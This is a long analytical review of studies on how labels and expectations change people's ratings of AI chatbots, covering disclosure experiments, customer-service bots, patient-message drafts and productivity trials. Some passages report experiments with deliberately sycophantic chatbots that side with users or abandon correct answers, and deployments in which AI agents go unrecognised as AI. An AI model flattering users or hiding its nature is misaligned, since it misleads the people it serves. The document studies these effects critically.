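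Whether the chatbot met expectations may be another measure of the change in ratings, not a cause of it. After each task, participants said whether the chatbot had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations, which roughly measures the difference between what they thought of it afterwards and what they had expected. The change in their ratings measures roughly the same difference. If someone starts with low expectations, the chatbot can easily exceed them, and their rating also has plenty of room to rise.

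Morabito and colleagues reply that the two measures use different scales, come at different times and refer to different things. The correlation therefore doesn't come merely from asking the same question twice, but a person's general liking for the chatbot could still influence both answers. The correlation was strongest for the acronym task, the last one before the final questionnaires, possibly because people's most recent impression affected all the answers that followed. However, the acronym task was also the most open-ended.

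The paper describes confidence as a fully independent predictor because it concerns the user's ability, not the model's. But participants rated statements such as "I was able to write the most convincing message using the chatbot", which are partly about the chatbot. Confidence also rose more among people who produced better work (a correlation of 0.21), so quality may have affected ratings by making people feel more capable.

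There is good evidence here that descriptions change what people expect of a chatbot, but much weaker evidence that descriptions matter more than performance in final ratings or in the leaderboard votes to which the paper extends its argument.

### When modest descriptions raise ratings

If exceeding users' expectations raises their ratings enough, a company should describe its system modestly. Khadpe and colleagues found such an effect in an experiment in which 260 people planned a holiday with a supposed AI. Participants first read a short description that compared the AI to, for example, a toddler or a shrewd executive. A hidden person who didn't know which description the participant had read wrote all the replies.

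People who read descriptions suggesting low competence found the system more usable, and were more willing to adopt and cooperate with it, than people who read descriptions suggesting high competence. In the formula, b was therefore greater than a. In a second experiment with more descriptions, willingness to adopt the system fell rapidly as the described competence rose.

By contrast, people rated an AI more highly and talked to it for longer when its description suggested warmth. Perhaps this is because users can easily tell whether a travel assistant has understood their dates, but its warmth is more open to interpretation, so they tend to see the warmth they expected.

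The hidden human probably made low expectations unusually easy to exceed. People who expect a toddler's competence will be impressed to get an adult's help with their travel plans. A chatbot that misunderstood half of what people typed might gain nothing from a modest description. Modest descriptions also have a drawback, because in a third experiment people were keener to try systems whose descriptions suggested high competence.

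Kocielnik and colleagues tested honest descriptions of an assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails and was right only half the time. People in early tests expected it to be right about 75% of the time. Those shown a gauge with its true accuracy expected accuracy 11.5 percentage points lower than those who didn't see the gauge.

In a second experiment, people used the assistant to deal with 20 emails. Some had first seen the gauge, an explanation with examples, or a slider for adjusting how readily the assistant detected requests. Their acceptance of the assistant averaged 5.40 on a seven-point scale, not significantly higher than the 5.25 among people who had seen none of these. The researchers then looked separately at two versions of the assistant, and acceptance rose significantly only for the one designed to avoid false alarms. They had combined the gauge with the explanation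 and the slider, so the improvement can't be credited to lower expectations alone.

In the same experiment, two versions of the assistant were each right about ten of the 20 emails. One raised eight false alarms and missed two requests, while the other raised two false alarms and missed eight requests. People thought the version with more false alarms was about 13 percentage points more accurate. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that users can recover from a false alarm more easily than from a missed request. A user's P can therefore differ from the system's measured accuracy even when nobody has misdescribed the system.

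Khadpe and colleagues' results point in the opposite direction from the gap that Morabito and colleagues claim persisted. The descriptions may explain some of this, because a toddler and an executive differ much more than two models from the same company do, and people may notice only large disappointments. Morabito and colleagues also asked their questions repeatedly, which may have encouraged participants to stay consistent.

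### Caring and manipulative chatbots

Descriptions of a chatbot's motives are harder to check than descriptions of its ability. In a 2023 experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab and colleagues, some people expected a caring chatbot and others one with bad intentions. Those who expected a caring one reported a more positive interaction, according to Scientific American. This looks like assimilation, as with Khadpe and colleagues' descriptions of warmth. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that presentation can also change which mental capacities people think a language model has.

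The chatbot in Pataranutaporn's experiment responded differently depending on what users assumed about it. Someone who expects kindness may write in a friendlier way and get friendlier replies. Users given different descriptions of the chatbot then rate different conversations, and their ratings may differ partly because the conversations did. Attribution experiments don't have this problem, because a poem stays the same whatever the reader believes about its author. To find out how much the conversations differed, researchers could ask people who haven't seen the descriptions to rate the transcripts.

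### Models presented as energy-efficient

Companies may also lower expectations without meaning to. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered 365 people in Britain a choice between two AI models, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Some people also saw energy labels, which gave the five-star model an F (poor) and the three-star model a B (good). Both options were the same model, GPT-4o mini.

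The energy labels raised the share of people choosing the three-star model from 4.7% to 39.3%. Among the 173 people who saw the labels, those who chose the efficient model reported lower quality (a median of 5.00, against 5.33 for the other option) and lower satisfaction (5.33 against 6.00). Both differences were statistically significant. The two groups wrote prompts of similar number and length.

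Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, but people chose their own model. Those who gave up two stars to save energy may have been harder to please, or already less enthusiastic about AI. Comparing only people who saw the energy labels doesn't solve this, because they also chose their model. If the presentation did lower the ratings, the three stars are at least as likely a cause as the energy label, since they directly indicated a worse model. Researchers could settle both questions by assigning people to a model at random and varying the stars and the energy label separately.

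## Changed experience, changed answer or reasonable inference

Suppose someone rates a chatbot's advice about a rash three out of five, but would have rated the same words four if they had appeared under a doctor's name. The label may have changed the experience, so that the advice seemed colder or less clear. It may have changed only the answer, because the person disapproves of AI doctors or guesses that the researchers expect a low score. Or the person may have used the label as information. If chatbots misjudge rashes more often than doctors, and nobody at the chatbot's company will answer for a mistake, a lower score is reasonable.

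All three can happen at once, but they predict different things.

| | Ratings | Behaviour | Eyes and brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed experience | Fall mainly when people see the label before the output | People choose the output less, because they like it less | Responses differ while people look or read |
| Changed answer | Fall even when the label comes afterwards | No change | No change until people think about their answer |
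| Reasonable inference | Fall even when the label comes afterwards, mostly for qualities that people can't check | People rely on the output less and check it more | People may look more carefully, but needn't feel differently |

### Labels that come after the output

In *Try it, you'll like it*, Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006) had pub customers compare ordinary beer with the same beer plus a few drops of balsamic vinegar. Some customers never learned about the vinegar, some learned before tasting, and some learned after tasting but before stating a preference. Learning about the vinegar significantly reduced preference for the vinegar beer only when customers learned before tasting. Customers who just wanted to give a sensible-sounding answer could have done so equally well if they learned afterwards, so knowing beforehand probably changed the experience of drinking the beer.

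Expecting vinegar may not have changed the taste itself. In *The Effects of Expectations on Perception*, Williams (2007) points out that people who expected it may have tried not to notice the flavour. Williams ran a similar experiment with full-strength and diluted lemonade and found only very weak support for the beer result, in men but not in women.

Labels that people see afterwards do seem to lower ratings of AI work. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 people in Japan to rate the writers of texts such as apology letters and news reports. They then told participants what share of each text AI had supposedly generated or edited, and asked the same questions again. Ratings of the writer's trustworthiness, competence and likability fell more when the stated share was larger. *Beauty Is Human* cites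 an experiment that found a similar fall for images.

The announcement can't have changed people's first reading, because they had already read the text and rated its author. But the text stayed on screen with the supposed AI sentences highlighted, so people could reread it and experience it differently. In 132 of 929 comments, they complained of things like a mechanical style. In another 144, they doubted the author's credibility or expertise. One participant objected that the author might not have checked the AI's information, which is a reasonable inference. Response bias may also have contributed, because asking the same questions straight after the announcement made the study's purpose fairly obvious.

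In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) asked each participant for ratings only once. They showed 3,861 British adults a news-style article about universal basic income, and about half saw a notice at the end that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Most participants had presumably read the article before they reached the notice, so it is again unlikely that the notice lowered ratings by changing their experience of reading.

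### When a lower rating of the same output is correct

Someone who rates the reliability of tax advice is usually estimating something they can't fully see. A sensible estimate combines what they believed beforehand (the *prior*) with how good the advice looks. Bayes' rule gives each of these a weight equal to its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. If both uncertainties follow bell curves, then:

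Rating = (prior precision × prior + observation precision × observation) ÷ (prior precision + observation precision)

Suppose the advice looks like a 4.5 out of 5. The user believes that human advisers' answers average 4.0 and chatbots' average 3.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the prior's precision is 4. The user knows little about tax, and their impression of an answer is typically off by about one point, so the observation's precision is 1.

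Human label: (4 × 4.0 + 1 × 4.5) ÷ 5 = 4.1

AI label: (4 × 3.0 + 1 × 4.5) ÷ 5 = 3.3

The label effect is −0.8. An accountant whose impressions are off by only 0.25 points has an observation precision of 16, and would rate the same advice 4.4 under the human label and 4.2 under the AI label, a label effect of −0.2. If users are making inferences from the label, its effect should therefore be large where they can't check the output and small where they can. This fits Reis and colleagues' finding that an AI label lowered ratings of how reliable medical advice was but not of how comprehensible it was.

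If the user's beliefs about chatbots are accurate, 3.3 is the right estimate, because the chatbot answers that look like a 4.5 to this user have a true average of 3.3. Rating them 4.1 would be trusting them too much. In an attribution experiment, however, researchers assign the labels at random, so the label is unrelated to the text's quality. Participants don't know this, so they can reason well and still misjudge the text.

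A lower rating can also be correct for one particular text if the question covers something that depends on the source. A client may be able to claim compensation from a tax adviser who makes a mistake. If the chatbot's operator accepts no liability, the same advice is worth less from the chatbot. Some people also value the effort behind a piece of work for its own sake.

The rating is wrong when the prior is out of date. Suppose chatbots have improved, and their answers now average 4.0. The advice then deserves 4.1, but a user who still assumes an average of 3.0 gives it 3.3. This user needn't be prejudiced, because 3.0 may have been accurate two years earlier. People in Biswas and colleagues' experiment revised their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires, so outdated priors are probably common.

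Users can also be too sure of a prior that is right on average. If chatbot answers do average 3.0 but have a standard deviation of 1, the prior's precision should be only 1, and the advice should get a rating of 3.75.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the accuracy penalty came partly from unfamiliarity. They ran their survey in mid-2024, when 53% of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. Before the article, half of the participants read a few sentences explaining that generative AI can produce human-like writing and that news organisations had started using it. The researchers expected the explanation to increase the penalty, but it reduced it by 0.16 points. Together with the average penalty, this implies a penalty of about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it.

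Someone who knows little about AI should have less certain expectations of it and rely more on the article itself, so the larger penalty when no explanation was given doesn't look like careful inference. But the explanation also made AI in newsrooms sound normal, which may have changed which answers people felt comfortable giving.

The formula also predicts that attitudes to AI matter more when people think AI produced the output, as Todasco and Cesare found for recommendations of short stories. Dislike of AI alone would produce the same pattern, so this finding doesn't show whether inference or response bias is responsible.

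### Brain responses and eye movements

People can easily adjust a rating to please a researcher, but they have much less control over their brain activity. Mitrevska and colleagues recorded EEG (voltage changes at the scalp) and eye movements while 30 people looked at 240 faces, half of them photographs and half AI-generated. Each face appeared for four seconds, either unlabeled or labeled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human". The researchers used both labels on both kinds of face, so some labels were false.

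The EEG analysis covered three brain responses. The *N2* is linked to noticing something unexpected or relevant, the *P3* to revising a first interpretation, and the *late positive potential* (LPP) to emotional engagement. A *fixation* is a moment when the eyes rest on one spot.

| Measure | Effect of the label | Effect of the actual source |
|---|---|---|
| N2, 200 to 350 milliseconds | Slightly larger with a label, most clearly a true one | None detected |
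| P3, 300 to 500 milliseconds | Slightly larger with a false label | None detected |
| LPP, 400 to 800 milliseconds | None detected | None detected |
| Time to first fixation | None detected | None detected |
| Number of fixations | About 4% more on AI faces, almost no change on human ones | Unclear |
| Length of fixations | About 5% shorter | About 2% shorter on AI faces |

Mitrevska and colleagues conclude that people first notice the label and then compare it with the face, without any change in their emotional response. The evidence for both steps is weak, because the 95% intervals for the N2 and P3 effects include zero. The label was in a white box in the corner of the picture, so people had to move their eyes to read it. An eye movement usually takes about a fifth of a second to start, so the N2 may be a response to the sight of the box rather than the meaning of the label. The eye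 movement also leaves little time to read the label before the P3.

Looking at the label may have added short fixations without changing how anyone saw the face. This wouldn't explain why the number of fixations rose almost only for AI faces, but the two sets of faces also differed in background, clothing and skin texture, any of which could have affected where people looked.

The researchers suggest that labels matter because viewers can't tell real faces from AI ones, even though they deliberately selected AI faces that earlier raters had recognised as AI. Those faces scored an average of 78 on a scale from 0 (definitely human) to 100 (definitely AI). A "Made by a human" label on such a face contradicts what people can see. A false label on a well-written paragraph might not produce the same response, because readers usually can't see that it's false.

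Mitrevska and colleagues also describe an experiment by Eiserbeck and colleagues that gives stronger evidence of a changed experience. When people believed that a real photograph of a smiling person was AI-generated, much of the usual early emotional response disappeared. Angry faces produced the same response either way. A label may therefore change what people feel about some images but not others.

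These findings don't settle how people rate chatbots. Mitrevska and colleagues' participants rated only whether AI had made each picture and how confident they were, so nobody knows whether the people with larger brain responses would also have liked or trusted the faces less. People take in a face in under a second, whereas a chatbot rating may follow several minutes of typing, reading and checking. Researchers also can't use a brain response to tell a changed experience from an inference, because reconsidering a face in light of its label involves brain activity too.

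### Labels that change opinions more than influence

Researchers can also examine what people do with the output. If a label makes people trust a chatbot less, the chatbot's advice should affect them less. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever the user had done as justified.

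Some people saw no banner above the chat, and some saw one saying that the chatbot was AI. Others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. For some of them, the warning added that this harms relationships and well-being. The effects below are in standard deviations, compared with no banner.

| | Warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
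| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived quality of replies | Not significant | −0.14 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything, perhaps because people already knew that they were talking to a chatbot.

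Ibrahim and colleagues' results are less clear than their conclusion that the warnings changed perceptions but not influence. The warnings reduced people's belief that they had been in the right by almost as much as they reduced perceived objectivity, although only the second change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals for the change in that belief extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. There is good evidence against a useful effect only for the longer warning's effect on the intention to repair the conflict, where the interval ends at an improvement of 0.09. Even there, the researchers measured only intentions and did not check whether participants apologised.

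The warning banner in this experiment was true. The model would have taken almost anyone's side, which a person can't discover from one conversation. People who rated it as less objective after reading the warning were therefore more accurate than people who saw no banner.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured influence more directly by asking 1,601 Americans about a policy before and after they read an AI-written argument. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some nothing about the author. The arguments moved support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people given the AI label, 94.6% believed it.

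Support rose by 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval, 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more), so the AI label could have removed almost a third of the persuasive effect or none of it. The difference between the AI label and no label was only 0.1 points. But ratings of the argument's accuracy didn't change significantly either, so this experiment doesn't show a gap between people's opinion of an argument and its influence on them. The label changed what people believed about the author but little else, possibly because it described the AI as an expert.

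Wang and colleagues did find such a gap. Their notice lowered perceived accuracy and interest in basic income, but support for the policy fell by only 0.02 points on a five-point scale, which was not statistically significant.

A gap like this suggests response bias, where people mark AI work down but react to it as they would have anyway. However, someone can reasonably trust a source less and still accept an argument they have checked themselves. Views on basic income also depend on values, which one article is unlikely to change. With the flattering chatbot, feelings may matter more than trust, because the warnings didn't significantly reduce how understood and validated people felt.

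### From a changed rating to an invalid score

It is tempting to go straight from "belief changes the rating" to "the rating is invalid". The argument needs more premises than that:

1. Belief changes the ratings that these users give this system.
2. The organisation wants the score to measure something that doesn't include the users' beliefs.
3. Those beliefs are not an accurate guide to what it wants to measure.
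4. The change is large enough to affect a decision.

There is good evidence for the first premise when people rate finished writing and art, but much less when they rate a live chatbot.

The second is true by definition if the organisation wants to measure output quality, but false if it wants to measure the user's whole experience. The *user experience* entry in Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, gives the standard definition, which includes users' beliefs before, during and after use and lists brand image among the causes. A customer who enjoys a service less because a machine provides it, or because the company seems to have brought in the machine to save money, has had a worse experience, and the company may lose that customer even if every answer was correct.

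The third premise is false when users' priors are accurate, but even accurate priors can make a score less useful. An organisation that surveys its users mostly wants to know what they observed, but their ratings combine that with what they already believed. Surveying more people doesn't help if they share the same prior. A thousand users like the one with the tax question would still give an average of 3.3. If the chatbot's answers improved enough to look one point better, the average would rise by only 0.2, because the prior has 80% of the weight. The score would rise further only as users revised their priors.

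Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the comparison. If a company tests two versions of one chatbot on similar users, beliefs about AI should affect both versions about equally, and the better one should still score higher, though by less than the real difference in quality. In a comparison between a chatbot and human staff, or between a famous brand and an unknown one, beliefs may affect the two ratings differently, so the better option may not score higher.

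| What belief changed | As a measure of output quality | As a measure of the whole experience |
|---|---|---|
| The experience | Error | Valid |
| Only the answer | Error | Error |
| The user's inference, from an accurate prior | Reasonable, but slow to register improvements | Valid |
| The user's inference, from an outdated prior | Error | Valid, though correcting the belief might improve the experience |

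Only response bias makes the score wrong for both purposes. Otherwise, the same score can measure one thing well and another badly. The asthma patients' reports, for example, may have been accurate about their comfort but were a poor guide to their airflow.

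## Satisfaction surveys of AI systems in use

A company could measure how much belief affects its satisfaction score by telling a random half of its customers that an AI would answer them and the other half that a person would, then giving everyone the same service and comparing the survey answers. Few companies would deceive their customers like this, but the test is a useful standard for other studies because it asks about satisfaction, involves customers with real problems of their own, and varies their beliefs at random. Ordinary customer surveys don't assign beliefs at random, and the participants in most laboratory experiments aren't trying to solve real problems of their own.

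### AI-drafted replies to patients

Some American health systems use AI to draft replies to messages patients send their doctors through an online portal. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, studied how patients feel about this. In late 2023 they sent members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System three surveys over three weeks. Each survey showed a message from an imaginary patient and a reply. The patient wanted a repeat prescription, asked about a side effect, or had a scan that might show cancer.

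Physicians wrote some of the replies and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which physicians checked and barely changed. Some replies came with a statement that AI had written them, some with a statement that a human had, and some with neither. The researchers used all 18 combinations of topic, author and statement.

On a five-point scale, people were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with the physicians'. They also felt 0.43 points more cared for, perhaps because the AI's replies were longer and more detailed. But labeling a reply as AI lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with labeling it as human, and by 0.09 points compared with no label. The effects of author and label did not interact significantly, so if every reply had been labeled truthfully, the AI's lead in satisfaction would have been about 0.17 points.

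Satisfaction was 82% when replies were labelled as human, 81% when they had no label and 78% when they were labelled as AI. Cavalier and colleagues consider this effect small because more than three-quarters of people were satisfied whatever the label. It looks larger by comparison with the effect of the actual author. Satisfaction was 75.6% for physicians' replies and 85.0% for AI replies, a difference of about nine points, so the four-point label effect was more than two-fifths as large. A hospital that began labelling its AI replies could expect satisfaction to fall by about three points even if the replies stayed the same.

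The respondents had not sent any of these messages themselves, though. They may have cared more or less about who wrote the answer than a real patient would after waiting two days to hear about a scan. The label effect did not vary significantly with the seriousness of the topic, which is mildly reassuring, but all three topics were hypothetical.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated messages or old ones with the names removed. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, so a statement that AI wrote the reply would often be wrong. When Cavalier and colleagues asked people to rank five ways of disclosing AI involvement, the most popular first choice was a statement that the doctor had written the message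 with the support of automated tools. They didn't test how that wording affects satisfaction.

### Customers who think they are talking to a bot

Older evidence comes from customer service, where people at least dealt with the service themselves. Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots* that people rated identical service lower when it came from a bot than when it came from a human. The settings included coffee shops, hotel bookings and phone companies. The researchers told some participants that their chatbot was human, and people gave lower ratings when they thought they were dealing with a bot, whether or not they were, according to the University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers*.

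*Creating Customer Service Bots That People Don't Hate* (Boegershausen, Castelo and colleagues, 2023) reports that customers thought companies used bots to cut costs and increase profits at the customers' expense. This explanation concerns beliefs about the company's motives and has little to do with how well the bots work. A customer could trust a chatbot's answers completely and still resent having to use it.

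In one of the experiments, a bot that answered every question and was much faster than a human got higher satisfaction ratings than the human did. Customers may still have suspected the company's motives just as much, because the bot's speed could have outweighed their suspicion. For example, if suspicion lowers a rating by 0.4 points and a much faster reply raises it by 0.6, the bot still leads by 0.2. This reading fits the team's advice that companies offer either a bot that is clearly better than a human or a discount to make up for one that isn't.

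When these experiments were run, many bots couldn't help with most questions and often just transferred people to a human, as Castelo put it, so low expectations were fairly accurate. People who have since used a good chatbot may react differently, although a better chatbot gives them no reason to doubt that the company is saving money.

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker in *Machines vs. Humans*, an experiment often cited as evidence of how much customers dislike bots. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. If 20 in 100 customers would have bought from the undisclosed chatbot, about four would have bought from the disclosed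 one.

That effect is far larger than any effect on ratings in the studies of patients or service bots, but it is an effect on purchases. A customer who hears at the start of an unwanted call that a machine is speaking may hang up. The purchase rate then reflects people's willingness to listen to a machine at all, not their opinion of its service.

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a much smaller effect in a similar experiment. A Chinese freight platform's voice chatbot called 11,000 truck drivers, and saying at the start that it was a chatbot reduced the response rate by about 11%. Drivers who heard the disclosure were more likely to hang up, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler, the University of North Carolina's business school. Drivers may have more reason to listen to a dispatcher than customers have to listen to a sales pitch,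 which could explain much of the difference. The journal's reference number for the paper dates from 2022, so the calls probably took place before ChatGPT existed.

People can also mistake a human for a bot. Zhang and Narayandas studied more than 250,000 customer service chats in which some human agents received AI-written reply suggestions. The suggestions made agents 22% faster and their messages more empathetic and informative. But some customers had first dealt with a fully automated bot that failed to solve their problem. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, if the human who took over replied very quickly, these customers suspected they were still talking to a bot and their messages became more negative, while slower replies improved their mood.

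So speed improves the service and is also a clue to who is providing it. Castelo and colleagues' participants liked a fast bot, while these customers disliked a fast human because the speed made the human seem like a bot. It is less certain that speed acts as a clue than that it improves the service. The appendix to *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* explains that the company gave agents the AI tool on different dates and that the researchers checked that the timing was effectively random, but nobody randomised what customers believed. A customer who has just explained a problem to a bot might also dislike an instant reply because it suggests that the agent hasn't read the earlier messages.

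### A vendor's claim about undisclosed AI

More recent figures come mainly from companies that sell AI. One is Gradient Labs, which sells customer service software to financial firms. Compare the Cloud's *Customers Rate AI Support Higher When They Don't Know It's AI* reports that Gradient Labs' AI agents get higher satisfaction scores than human teams, "but only when customers are unaware" of the AI. The article mentions data from over 32 million users. If the claim were true, it would be the best available evidence of a label effect in real satisfaction surveys.

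The claim probably comes from an interview with the company's chief executive, Dimitri Masin, in Crowdfund Insider's *How Gradient Labs Takes Agentic Customer Service Well Past The Usual 15%*. Masin said that half of companies don't tell customers when they are talking to AI, and that at almost every one of those companies the AI scores higher than the best human. He gave no figure for customers who were told, and the AI might score just as well with them, so the interview doesn't support the word "only".

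In the notation used earlier, Masin's claim is that Y(AI, human) is higher than Y(human, human), assuming that customers who aren't told take the AI for a person. Some customers apparently do take it for a person. FinTech Connect (2025) reports that customers of the motor insurer Zego rated the AI as the best "human" on the team, and that satisfaction rose from 61% to 77%. If customers believe that a person is answering in both cases, the difference in ratings is a source effect and not a label effect, provided that the AI and the staff deal with similar customers.

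An AI system and the staff who work alongside it probably don't serve the same mix of customers. Gradient Labs reports that its AI resolves 80 to 90% of queries in mature deployments, which suggests that staff get the queries it can't resolve. Suppose the AI and the staff would both average 4.2 with the same customers. If the AI passes its hardest cases to staff, and half of the staff's customers now arrive annoyed and give a 3, the staff average falls to 3.6. The AI then scores 0.6 points higher than the staff, partly because customers it failed to help are rating the staff instead.

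Customers who aren't told who is answering may be unsure, instead of assuming that it is a person. In the laboratory experiments of *Chatbots in Disguise*, participants complained to a food delivery service. Some knew that they were dealing with a human, a chatbot or a ChatGPT-based agent, and others did not know which. Those who did not know were the least satisfied, the reverse of what one would expect from the headline about Gradient Labs. Not knowing who is answering may bother people more than knowing that it is AI. But the participants complained as part of an experiment, so this is also weak evidence about real customers.

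### Accusations of AI authorship in book reviews

In public product reviews, people sometimes say without being asked whether they think AI made the product. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* analyses 863 Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books, all with ratings of three stars or fewer. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and 38 reviews (4.4%) reached the threshold for suspicion. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI and no higher than 5.7% in any other category.

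Some of the accusations were certainly false. One reviewer thought a 2018 book was mostly AI-generated, and another thought a 2019 book read as if the author had copied it from ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. Other accusations looked well founded. Reviewers of some gardening books pointed to AI-generated pictures or to authors who didn't seem to exist.

Reviewers who suspected that AI had written a book complained much more about shallow content and poor presentation than other critical reviewers did. As with the poems and pictures, either the suspicion or the dislike may have come first. AI may also have written some of these books badly. The study can't show how much suspicion lowers a rating, because it looked for suspicion only in reviews with low ratings.

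The study suggests that a book's star rating reveals little about whether readers suspect AI. The book that attracted the most accusations averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews, although half of the 18 critical reviewers in the sample suspected AI. Even if 100 reviewers had each taken off two stars for this reason, the average would have fallen by only 0.04. The suspected books also ranked about as high on Amazon's bestseller lists as the others, but the study included only bestsellers, so it would have missed any book that suspicion had kept off those lists.

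### Perceived and measured productivity

Employers often ask staff how much time AI saves them. Beliefs about AI could affect these estimates, as they could satisfaction scores, but researchers can compare the estimates with the time the work took. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 software developers, who listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for that task. After the study, the developers estimated how much AI had changed the time they took.

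| | Effect of allowing AI on time | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured over 246 tasks | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The size of the measured slowdown is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving. The measurement also depends on developers' own records of how long each task took. The researchers calculated AI's effect by comparing tasks done with and without it, so developers didn't have to judge that effect themselves. If enthusiasm made developers understate the time they spent when using AI, the true slowdown was larger than the measured one.

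The trial didn't vary what developers expected, so we can't tell from the first two rows of the table whether expecting to save 24% of their time led them to believe that they had saved 20%. They could have been wrong afterwards for other reasons. They did each task only once, so they couldn't compare how long it took with and without AI. Writing code with AI may be less tiring, which could make the time seem shorter even to someone with no expectations. Developers may also remember the tasks on which AI worked very well more easily than the ones on which it wasted half an hour.

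The forecast and the later estimate may be similar because the same mistaken idea of how AI helps produced both. Economics experts predicted time savings of 39% and machine learning experts predicted 38%, though neither group did any of the tasks. To demonstrate an expectancy effect, researchers would have to tell some developers that AI speeds up such work and others that it slows it down, and then find that the two groups took the same time but estimated different savings.

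In the live pilots that Guo and colleagues reviewed, many clinicians felt that AI-drafted replies reduced their burden, although the measured time savings were inconsistent. Both findings can be correct, since editing a draft may take as long as writing a reply but feel easier. In that case, an employer would be wrong to treat reports of less burden as evidence of time saved.

Ratings can also differ from quality for reasons other than users' beliefs about AI. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had people discuss policies or draft emails with one of four versions of the same model. On a test in which a user repeatedly challenges the model's answers, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for a version instructed to agree with the user. Participants were less satisfied with the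 accurate version than with any of the others. The final emails were about equally good with every version, so participants apparently disliked the accurate version's manner. A company that saw high accuracy and low satisfaction might blame distrust of AI when users actually found its chatbot too blunt.

The gap between reports and measurements extends well beyond one trial. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and tallied 167 productivity results by direction.

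| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers perceived (90 results) | 71.1% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Objective measures (77 results) | 54.5% | 29.9% | 14.3% | 1.3% |

These results come from different studies of different people, and some studies contributed several results, so part of the difference may be due to what each study examined. The wording of the questions may also contribute. A developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that nothing changed or that the tool made things worse, and the answer doesn't show which.

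Five of the eight results about the quality of the AI tools themselves were negative, mostly because developers complained about inaccurate output. If general goodwill towards AI had raised developers' other ratings, it would presumably have raised these too.

### Later evidence from METR

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but it considers the estimates unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial.

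Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for half of their tasks, and some refused to take part in the trial. The trial also paid $50 an hour, down from $150. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most, and probably understated the benefit. Self-selection can also bias results the other way. People volunteered for the British trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot to get the AI, so enthusiasts were probably overrepresented.

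In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had tripled their speed. Their median estimates of how much more valuable AI had made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

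METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They knew the first trial had found that people overestimate AI's help, so they may have lowered their own estimates, either to a more accurate level or too far. They may instead have done work that AI helps with less. METR leans towards the view that their estimates were more accurate. If knowing about the trial did lower their estimates, that would be a direct case of belief affecting a rating, but the staff differ from the other respondents in too many ways for the comparison to establish this.

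### How near each study comes to a real survey

The table compares the main studies with the imaginary test in which a company varies its customers' beliefs at random.

| Evidence | People's own problem or work | What it measures | Belief or label varied at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalier and colleagues, patient messages | No | Satisfaction | Yes |
| Castelo and colleagues, service bots | In part | Satisfaction | In part |
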